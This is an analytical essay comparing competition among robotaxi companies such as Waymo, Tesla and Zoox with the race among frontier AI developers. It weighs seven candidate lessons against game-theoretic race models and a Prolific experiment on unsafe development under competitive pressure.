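# How robotaxi competition differs from the race to build frontier AI, and which of its lessons carry over

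## The two races and what the comparison is used to argue

A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies in both fields are in a race, in the sense that arriving earlier brings a reward and being careful takes time. Robotaxi companies went through the awkward stages of such a race first, on public streets and in front of regulators, and writers on AI policy have looked to that history for lessons since at least 2023.

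Four differences make it harder to apply lessons from robotaxis to frontier AI. A robotaxi company needs permission from the places where it drives. When one of its cars hurts someone, the harm can usually be traced to a time, a place and a damaged vehicle. Its fleet grows car by car, at great expense, and it sells rides in one local market after another. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains frontier AI models, can release a model to most of the world in a single day, and any harm the model does may be hard to trace. How much these differences matter depends on which lesson is being drawn.

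### The robotaxi race in December 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads in the United States by a wide margin. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week this year, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays a breakdown by metropolitan area that adds up to at least 3,800 cars on 1 September, roughly two-thirds of them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 by late October. Unnamed people gave the news site Semafor the target in that title and a nearer one of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

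California accounts for most of the rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to report 1.53 million rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, which is up to seven in ten of the national figure. The same data cast doubt on Herger's guess of 4 million rides a month nationwide. Herger starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but the regulator's figures show 4.08 million across all of California in the third quarter, which is under 1.4 million a month. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in the state that quarter carried no passenger, so ride counts and mile counts give rather different measures of how much the cars are used.

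Waymo serves about fifteen cities, though counts published between September and December range from 13 to 16. At the start of September Herger gave 13 metropolitan areas, but listed 14 in the table below and remarked that San José would make it 15. A day later Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Las Vegas followed on 14 September. Cadena 3's *Waymo lanza su servicio de robotaxi en Las Vegas* called it the fifteenth market, apparently counting San Antonio, although Waymo had paused there. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, called it the sixteenth metropolitan area, which fits if San José counts separately. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, gave 15 cities at the end of October, and Infobae gave 15 markets in December. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway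 operations of its self-driving cars*, reported the company's own November figure of 13 operating areas, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts.

Tesla started later and from a much smaller base. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported that Tesla's driverless cars registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 cars to its Texas fleet over about the same six months. Registration is a loose measure because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla serves riders only in Texas and Florida so far. Nevada's transport authority has cleared it to run up to 5,000 cars around Las Vegas over the next year, but the chief engineer of its two-seat Cybercab said the company would be very happy to reach half that number, according to Cadena 3.

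Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, took the slowest approach by designing a vehicle from scratch, with no steering wheel and seats that face each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* reports that the company has carried more than 1 million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and that public service is due next in Atlanta, Miami and Austin.

Robotaxi companies compete for separate local markets, because a passenger in Nashville can't use a car in Phoenix. They measure progress by the square miles they serve. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five markets. Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that this is about the size of Tesla's whole zone in Houston.

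### The frontier AI race

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. DeepSeek is among several Chinese competitors. They compete for users, business customers and capital, and also for the lead, because a better model can help its maker build the next one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company's teams had used its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to ship 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Nobody outside Google has checked those figures, but they illustrate internal deployment, an AI developer's use of a model inside the company. A developer can benefit from a model this way before customers have access to it, whereas a robotaxi earns its owner very little until it carries passengers.

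Alphabet competes in both races, so its accounts give a sense of their relative scale. Its Gemini app has reached one billion users. *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that its AI models process nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) every minute for outside software. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, most of it on servers, networks and data centres for AI, and it plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Waymo's largest funding round, in February, valued the company at $126 billion and raised $16 billion, less than a third of Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending. The division that includes Waymo brought in $372 million in the third quarter, Hong notes, or 0.29 percent of Alphabet's sales.

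The overlap in ownership goes further. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) mentions Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, and Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX. This overlap is useful for the comparison because, if Waymo and Google handle risk differently, their shared owner's temperament is a poor explanation and the setting each works in is a better one.

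Both industries use staged release, giving access to a few users or places first and widening it later. Waymo began in Las Vegas with dozens of cars and invited riders gradually; it typically opens a new city to everyone within a month or two. Google is giving Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai called its strongest model, to selected cybersecurity experts before anyone else. Both races have also had interruptions this year. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work after incidents.

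### Who draws the comparison, and to what end

People have used the same stretch of automotive history to argue for more regulation of AI and for less of it.

An early argument for more regulation came from Missy Cummings, an engineer who had just finished a term as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Her 2023 article in IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, drew five lessons. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Failures are hard to predict. Statistical guessing is no substitute for judgement in unfamiliar situations. Models become outdated and need maintenance. Effects on the surrounding system also matter, since a single stopped car can block an ambulance. Cummings wanted regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly,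 but she opposed a ban or even a pause.

Cummings's count of at least 25 deaths linked to automotive AI is weak evidence about robotaxis because it includes driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, where a human is still supposed to be driving. She also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you. That was a reasonable way to rank the two dangers in 2023, but by 2026 the head of a leading AI developer was writing about models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

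The case for less regulation starts from road deaths that driverless cars might have prevented. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, discusses two 2017 bills in Congress, the AV START Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Both failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have saved all of them, but argue that earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have saved many. They conclude that states should leave rules on the training, testing and launch of leading AI models to the federal government.

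Frazier and Thierer make two claims, one about delay and one about a patchwork of state laws, and the evidence for the first is weaker than the death toll makes it seem. They don't estimate how many cars the bills would have put on the road, or when. Texas doesn't fit the claim about delay well. Its legislature allowed driverless vehicles in 2017, the year the federal bills stalled, but people in San Antonio couldn't hail one until 2026. Something other than the law, most likely the technology, held the cars back for much of that time. Permissive rules do seem to affect where companies go once the cars work. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas, told Texas Public Radio that such rules were one reason Waymo and Tesla started in Austin.

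In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared AI to cars to argue for a stronger regulator. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the best analogy for AI at its current stage is to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", technologies that a modern economy needs but that can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei has an interest here, since such a law would bind both his company and its rivals. His proposal draws more on airplanes than on cars, because his model agency is the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft design for the whole country,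 whereas robotaxi permits apply to particular places.

He explicitly limits the comparison. A time may come, perhaps soon, when the most powerful systems threaten all of humanity and look less like airplanes than like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. He thinks stricter measures may be necessary then. Any lesson that relies on learning from small failures would become unreliable, because the failures might be large.

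*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government authority, certify developers who opt in, and that those developers receive protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. The proposal excludes self-driving cars. Ball's tentative view is that existing law suits them reasonably well, and that the new problem is software that its operators can copy and scale without limit. This difference between the two products does not mean that robotaxis offer no lessons for frontier AI, and Ball does not claim that it does.

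Other writers use the comparison to consider how quickly AI will spread and which companies will survive. Andrej Karpathy, who once led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, published an essay in 2024 that treats self-driving as a case study for artificial general intelligence, in which the technology moved slowly and gradually from impressive demonstrations to a paid service. One AI app's billion users are hard to reconcile with such slow adoption, though trying an app is a much smaller step than trusting a machine to drive. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points to self-driving as an industry where the companies with better safety records have outlasted the others.

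### When a difference defeats a lesson

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may stop a lesson from one applying to the other. It does so only if the lesson depends on the feature that differs. For example, cars have wheels and AI models don't, but that alone doesn't stop a lesson about robotaxis from applying to frontier AI.

Open weights are published model parameters that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. The lesson that a regulator should be able to order a dangerous product out of service therefore doesn't carry over to a model whose weights have been published. A company should still report an accident honestly, because regulators will punish a lie more harshly than the accident, and that lesson applies whether or not the model can be withdrawn.

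### Seven candidate lessons

Robotaxi competition suggests seven lessons that might be applied to AI. Each holds only under certain conditions.

1. A company that is behind takes more risk. It has less to lose and a market to gain. The cost of a failure splits into private harm, which falls on the company itself, and external harm, which falls on everyone else, and the gamble is more tempting when the private part is small.

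2. Permission that an authority can narrow or withdraw lets it act before anyone dies. The usual tool is an operating restriction, a regulator's limit on where, when or how a robotaxi fleet may drive. The authority needs both the legal power and a product that is still within reach.

3. Expand in steps, and let the evidence from each step justify the next. The early steps have to resemble the later ones. Years of driving in Phoenix are thin evidence about snow.

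4. Count harm against exposure and a human baseline. Exposure is the amount of use against which harms are counted, such as miles driven. Human drivers supply the baseline for a robotaxi; for a model that writes software and answers medical questions, somebody has to choose one.

5. Concealing an incident costs more than the incident. The standard example is Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose robotaxi business collapsed. The lesson presupposes that outsiders have a fair chance of finding out.

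6. The careless competitor drops out and the careful one gains. For this to happen, customers or regulators must be able to tell the two apart, and one company's accident must not sink the whole industry.

7. Delay costs lives, so rules should not hold back a safer system. Frazier and Thierer's argument rests on this one. It requires evidence that the new system really is safer than what people use now, at the same task, and that the rules are what is holding it back.

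## What formal models of races say about which differences matter

Lesson 1, that a company which is behind takes more risk, is a claim about incentives, and formal models offer a way to check such claims. A modeler must state what each competitor wants, what it knows and who suffers when something goes wrong, and can then change one of these assumptions to see whether the recklessness goes away. The models' probabilities of disaster come from simplified worlds rather than measurements, so the direction in which a probability moves is more informative than its size.

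### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expect the model to fit other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability, c, between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect that risk.

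A team that wins the race without causing a disaster gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad it is to lose. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

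The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions. Differences in skill usually settle the race when μ is large, but when μ is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to get ahead, and no team takes any precautions. The outcome also depends on what the teams know, so the paper looks for a Nash equilibrium in each of three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows them all. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

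Suppose two teams know both teams' capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage. If the leader picks safety s and the runner-up stays back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). If the runner-up instead undercuts the leader with a safety level just below s − D, it wins the race and its expected payoff is about s − D. The two payoffs are equal when s = D/e. Above that level, the runner-up does better by undercutting, so D/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can choose full safety. The paper explains this result only in words, and the algebra confirms it.

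With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.4, it can keep a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could then expect a payoff of 0.3 either by winning at a safety level of 0.3 or by staying back (0.5 times 0.6).

In this model, the runner-up makes the leader careless by being ready to undercut it. The runner-up never causes the disaster itself, because it never wins. Lesson 1 should therefore include the point that a desperate laggard can also make the leader more dangerous.

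In the model, "enmity" (e) is how much a team loses when another wins, and it doesn't imply hatred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two rival countries, gives a safe loser a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Local markets lower enmity because a robotaxi company that loses Phoenix can still open in Nashville. If a company keeps 60 percent of the prize when a rival succeeds, e is 0.4 and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If it keeps nothing, e is 1 and the leader's safety level falls back to 0.2. Local markets lower enmity less when winning one city makes the next easier to win, because losing the first city then also hurts a company's chances in the next.

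The model's most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all teams know everything. At lower enmity the order can change. With e = 0.4 and μ = 0.4, the risk is 81 percent under private knowledge and 67 percent under public knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, whereas a leader that can see its rival's capability takes risks when the rival is close. The abstract's claim that danger rises as teams learn more is therefore too broad, although the risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability.

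More teams also mean more danger in most cases. With μ = 1, e = 1 and no information, each team's safety level falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five.

### Who bears the cost of a failure

In this model a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The private harm is what the winner loses, and the external harm includes what its rivals lose. This describes an AI system that helps someone start a pandemic reasonably well, but not a robotaxi that runs someone over, because the company responsible may lose its permits while its competitors keep driving and pick up its customers.

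The following change to the model is an extension made for this comparison, and none of the papers discussed here contains it. Suppose that a failure ruins only the company that fails, and that its rival inherits a prize worth v. A runner-up that stays back now has two ways to gain. The leader may succeed, which leaves the runner-up 1 − e, or fail, which leaves it v. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)v. Undercutting still brings it s − D. Setting the two equal gives

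s = (D + v) / (e + v).

With a lead of D = 0.2, e = 1 and an inheritance of v = 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of about 0.47, more than twice the original 0.2. With v = 0, the formula returns to D/e. As long as the lead is smaller than e, a larger inheritance always allows the leader more safety, because it gives the runner-up a reason to wait for the leader's mistake. The leader has no reason to wait for the runner-up's mistake. In the example, winning is worth 0.47 to the leader and waiting only about 0.37.

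In the same calculation, if a company survives a disaster with a payoff of 0.2 instead of losing everything, the safety level the leader can sustain drops from 0.47 to 0.35. Undercutting on safety becomes less risky for the company that does it, as lesson 1 predicts for cases where the harm to the company itself is small.

The extension has no term for harm to passengers, pedestrians or anyone else outside the race, so a company whose failure would injure a thousand strangers has the same incentives as one whose failure would injure nobody, if both would lose the same amount. It also assumes that people blame only the company responsible for a failure. If one accident discredits the whole industry, v falls to zero or lower. The extension also leaves out the option of not entering. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entry to learn from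 their rivals' experiments at no cost, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike.

Askell and colleagues wrote about AI competition in 2019 without a formal model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites them among writers who warn that race rhetoric and competition may undermine cooperation on responsible development. Where companies don't cooperate, markets, liability law and regulation can still reward safety, each under different conditions. Customers raise v when they leave a company for its rival after an accident, but they must know who was at fault. Courts reduce what a company keeps after a failure, but they can't take more than it has, so liability deters less when the damage exceeds the company's worth.

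A regulator can set a minimum safety level for everyone. In the original model with D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader responds to a minimum of 0.3 by raising its own safety level to 0.5. It no longer has to be careless to stay ahead, because the runner-up could win only by going below the minimum.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes the danger a developer ignores from the prize it pursues. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and speed also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize.

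In the model, when the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule on research effort, set to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, but each developer still ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds, the chance is 12 percent. If each developer takes all of that danger into account but still competes for the prize, the chance is 33 percent.

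Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose a strength for the contest that would make racing developers spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong. The result also depends on the assumed danger. Averaged over the two orders of removing the pressures, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

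The more durable finding is that two pressures to race, the gain from speed and the discounting of danger, multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed as one that counts all of it. Robotaxi companies that sell in separate cities and pay for their own crashes would face less of both pressures, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how hard AI developers will race.

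In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify another consequence of shared harm, which is that firms may keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. By contrast, a company that gives up on robotaxis no longer pays for robotaxi accidents.

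### Laggards, luck and secrecy

Being behind doesn't always make a competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader, so a close race is more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarizes an earlier version of this work as finding that a wider gap brings more risk when the rivals are very hostile.

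So lesson 1 should hold best where losing would badly harm a company and the laggard still has a chance of winning. Local markets may make losing less harmful to robotaxi companies than to frontier AI companies. If so, a reckless robotaxi laggard is a warning about frontier AI, but a patient one is only weak evidence that a frontier AI laggard would be patient too. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but they put only themselves at risk, not the other participants.

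In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter they call decisiveness, which sets how reliably a better performance wins. It ranges from low values, at which a weaker competitor can still win by chance, to very high values, at which the strongest always wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners then does more to improve a competitor's odds of winning.

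In the standard setting of Gan's model, each year of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and making it twice as sensitive raises it to 81 percent. A head start should matter less when a product spreads slowly, if rivals can still enter before the leader has filled the market.

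Including luck in the model also changes the conclusion about secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors who learn each other's capabilities either discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or discover that they are close and cut it drastically. Publishing capabilities makes the race safer overall except when decisiveness is high. The warning about public knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore depends a good deal on that paper's assumption that luck plays no part.

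Another reason to prefer openness is that it lets firms respond to each other's progress over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress and can speed up or slow down at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a shared disaster once the more advanced technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself, and at high levels only restraint can.

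Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because one firm can then build a larger lead before the other reacts. Seeing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners in a one-off race, but if the race continues, it also lets the firm respond when the rival abandons restraint. A rival that expects this response is less likely to abandon restraint.

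Robotaxis do much of their driving in public, so competitors can count the cars and ride in them, as well as read state registration figures. But an AI company can deploy a model internally for months without its competitors knowing. Secrecy may matter as much as some of the four differences that people usually cite, though it is not one of them.

### Rules on safety and rules on speed

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) considers when regulation would help. In its model, developers work through a series of steps. Each step earns them a little, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. At each step, a developer can follow safety procedures or ignore them. Ignoring them saves money and time but risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Developers copy strategies that earn more, with occasional mistakes and experiments, rather than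 calculating an optimal plan.

When the race is short and the final prize matters more than income along the way, the outcome depends on how much faster unsafe work is. If it is 1.5 times as fast, safe development is the better collective choice once the chance of a setback exceeds 33 percent, but developers adopt it on their own only above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they all cut corners although they would do better if none did, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, developers choose unsafe work and it gives them the highest average payoff, so regulation reduces their total payoff. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, unsafe development becomes rare if either the risk of a setback or the chance of detection is high enough.

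The case below 33 percent resembles lesson 7, the argument that delay leads to deaths. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes injuries to bystanders. The result supports lesson 7 only if the faster system is also safe for people outside the race.

They also report that their results don't change when participants share the setback instead of bearing it alone, which is hard to reconcile with Gan's finding that ignored harm matters a great deal. This may be because developers in one model copy what succeeds, while those in the other weigh the danger that their own speed adds.

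A rule that binds one competitor reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all of them. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the pace that would suit the group, the other two slow only part of the way. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

A requirement to do more safety work is also less effective if developers remain free to speed up. If every developer must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, racing developers raise the share they use for research from 50 to 75 percent, and the modeled chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on research lowers it to 4 percent. Robotaxi permits can cover both speed and safety. For example, Nevada's cap of 5,000 Tesla cars around Las Vegas limits how fast the fleet grows, regardless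 of how safe each car is.

Gan also finds that complete openness would slow AI developers to the common pace. If each developer published every discovery about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan acknowledges that in practice developers publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign competitors. Releasing a model's weights after training falls well short of complete openness.

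Most of these models assume that extra safety slows a competitor down. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), instead allows a developer to take computing power from its customers. It covers a single regulated developer and represents the rival only as a 12-month limit on any delay. In this model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without slowing capability research. Customers receive 11.5 percent less service over the period.

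This makes a safety requirement less of a disadvantage in a race than the Armstrong model implies, since a developer can meet it without falling behind. But slowing research may hurt customers less than this approach when a developer already uses most of its computing power for research or can't quickly shift that power to customers later.

### The four differences as model parameters

The table shows which model parameter corresponds to each claimed difference and how that difference affects safety in the robotaxi race. The effect is the opposite for frontier AI, to the extent that the claimed difference is real.

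| Claimed difference | Model parameter | Effect on safety for robotaxis | What could cancel the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis need local permission | A minimum safety level and a limit on pace, for every competitor | Higher | The rule binds only some competitors |
| People can see and trace the harm | v, the prize that a rival inherits, and the payoff that a company keeps after its own failure | Higher when v is large and the company keeps little | The public blames the whole industry |
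| Fleets grow slowly and need heavy capital | Decisiveness, or how much a head start improves the odds | Usually higher | Slow growth gives rivals time to catch up, and a smaller D lowers safety |
| Companies sell in local markets | e, the cost of losing | Higher | A win in one city helps to win the next |

The third row is the least certain. Slow growth makes a lead less decisive but may also make it smaller, and in the Armstrong model a small lead is dangerous. Heavy capital costs might limit the number of competitors, which usually makes a race safer, but frontier AI is at least as expensive, so the two races differ little in this respect.

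In every row, the formula D/e describes a single decision about a single prize, but real races have many prizes and no finish line. Waymo opens one city after another, AI developers release one model after another, and coming second this year doesn't end the contest. The formula therefore can't predict how a company will behave over ten years of competition.

Some later models answer part of this objection. In Han and colleagues' model, developers earn payoffs at every step, and safe behaviour is more common when those payoffs matter more than the final prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize. Firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Firms still race when the danger is low, so the pressure to hurry doesn't depend on a final prize.

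Having many prizes can also make a company more careful, because a company that expects income from future cities has more to lose from a crash today. This effect holds for robotaxis as long as each city remains a new contest. It may not hold for frontier AI if each model helps its developer build the next, because the small prizes would then add up to a large one and e would rise towards 1.

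## What experiments and surveys show about people under race pressure

In the models so far, competitors either work out their best move or copy whoever earns more. Real people are less consistent, so experiments are a useful check on lesson 1. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which people played a race much like the one Han and colleagues had modelled.

### A race for two pounds

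The experiment recruited 471 people on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company competing with one rival for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

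The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could not plan to speed up in the final round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

After the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

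Two players who always choose Unsafe will tie, so each faces the maximum risk. The table compares the expected earnings of such a pair with those of two players who always choose Safe, over an average race of nine rounds. It also shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected units each, both always Safe | Expected units each, both always Unsafe |
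|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

At the 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose Safe could expect nearly nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This may be partly because a single Unsafe choice can still raise a player's expected winnings. Suppose one player chooses Safe in all nine rounds and the other chooses Unsafe just once. The second player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent risk of losing everything. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for choosing Safe every time.

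### The planned tests found no effect

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference (t = −0.0101, p = 1 after correcting for multiple comparisons). A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict Unsafe choices either. They had measured it beforehand by asking each participant to pick one of six options, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

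The size of the risk may still matter a little, because the study was too small to detect a slight difference. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later, after participants had not behaved as the original model predicted. Players in that version chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, a statistically significant gap in a simple comparison of the groups. But 69 percent of these players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, and the gap is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and appetite for risk.

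### Copying a rival and falling behind

The claim in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran because their planned tests had found nothing. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe choice changed with the state of the race. The odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

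The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.640, or 0.607 after controlling for the player's own first-round choice). If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

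The apparent copying is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient is 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were careless throughout. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so each step behind raised them by about a third. This result is significant only if the analysis includes first-round choices. Without them, the coefficient is −0.238 and p is 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe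 again.

The game's rules also make this result hard to apply to companies. Players start level, so a player can fall behind only by being more careful, choosing Unsafe less often than the rival. A real company may be behind because it started late or has worse technology. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations, not causal effects, because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

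### Does private harm make companies careful?

The experiment gives little support to one reason for expecting robotaxi companies to behave better than AI developers, namely that a company should take more care when its own failures hurt it badly. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, and raising it from 10 to 60 percent made a modest one at best. If companies behaved like these players, increasing the harm they suffer from their own failures would achieve little once that harm was already large.

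Companies may well behave differently. The participants were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and any setback came after the race was over, so nobody could become more careful after seeing a rival fail. A robotaxi crash happens during the race, and passengers, competitors and regulators can all react to it. A trailing robotaxi company is also harmed by its own crashes, whereas a player who stayed behind in the experiment lost nothing by being careless. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore tested private harm without the public visibility or the regulator that robotaxi companies face.

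Their results also cannot show how people treat risks to others, since players endangered only themselves. Every participant had a rival, so the effect of the race itself on risk-taking cannot be measured against a group without competition.

Participants could copy a rival's carelessness because the screen showed them each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. An AI developer sees when a rival releases a model but may know little about how the rival tested it, so it might respond to carelessness that it only suspects.

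### Leaders and followers in other contests

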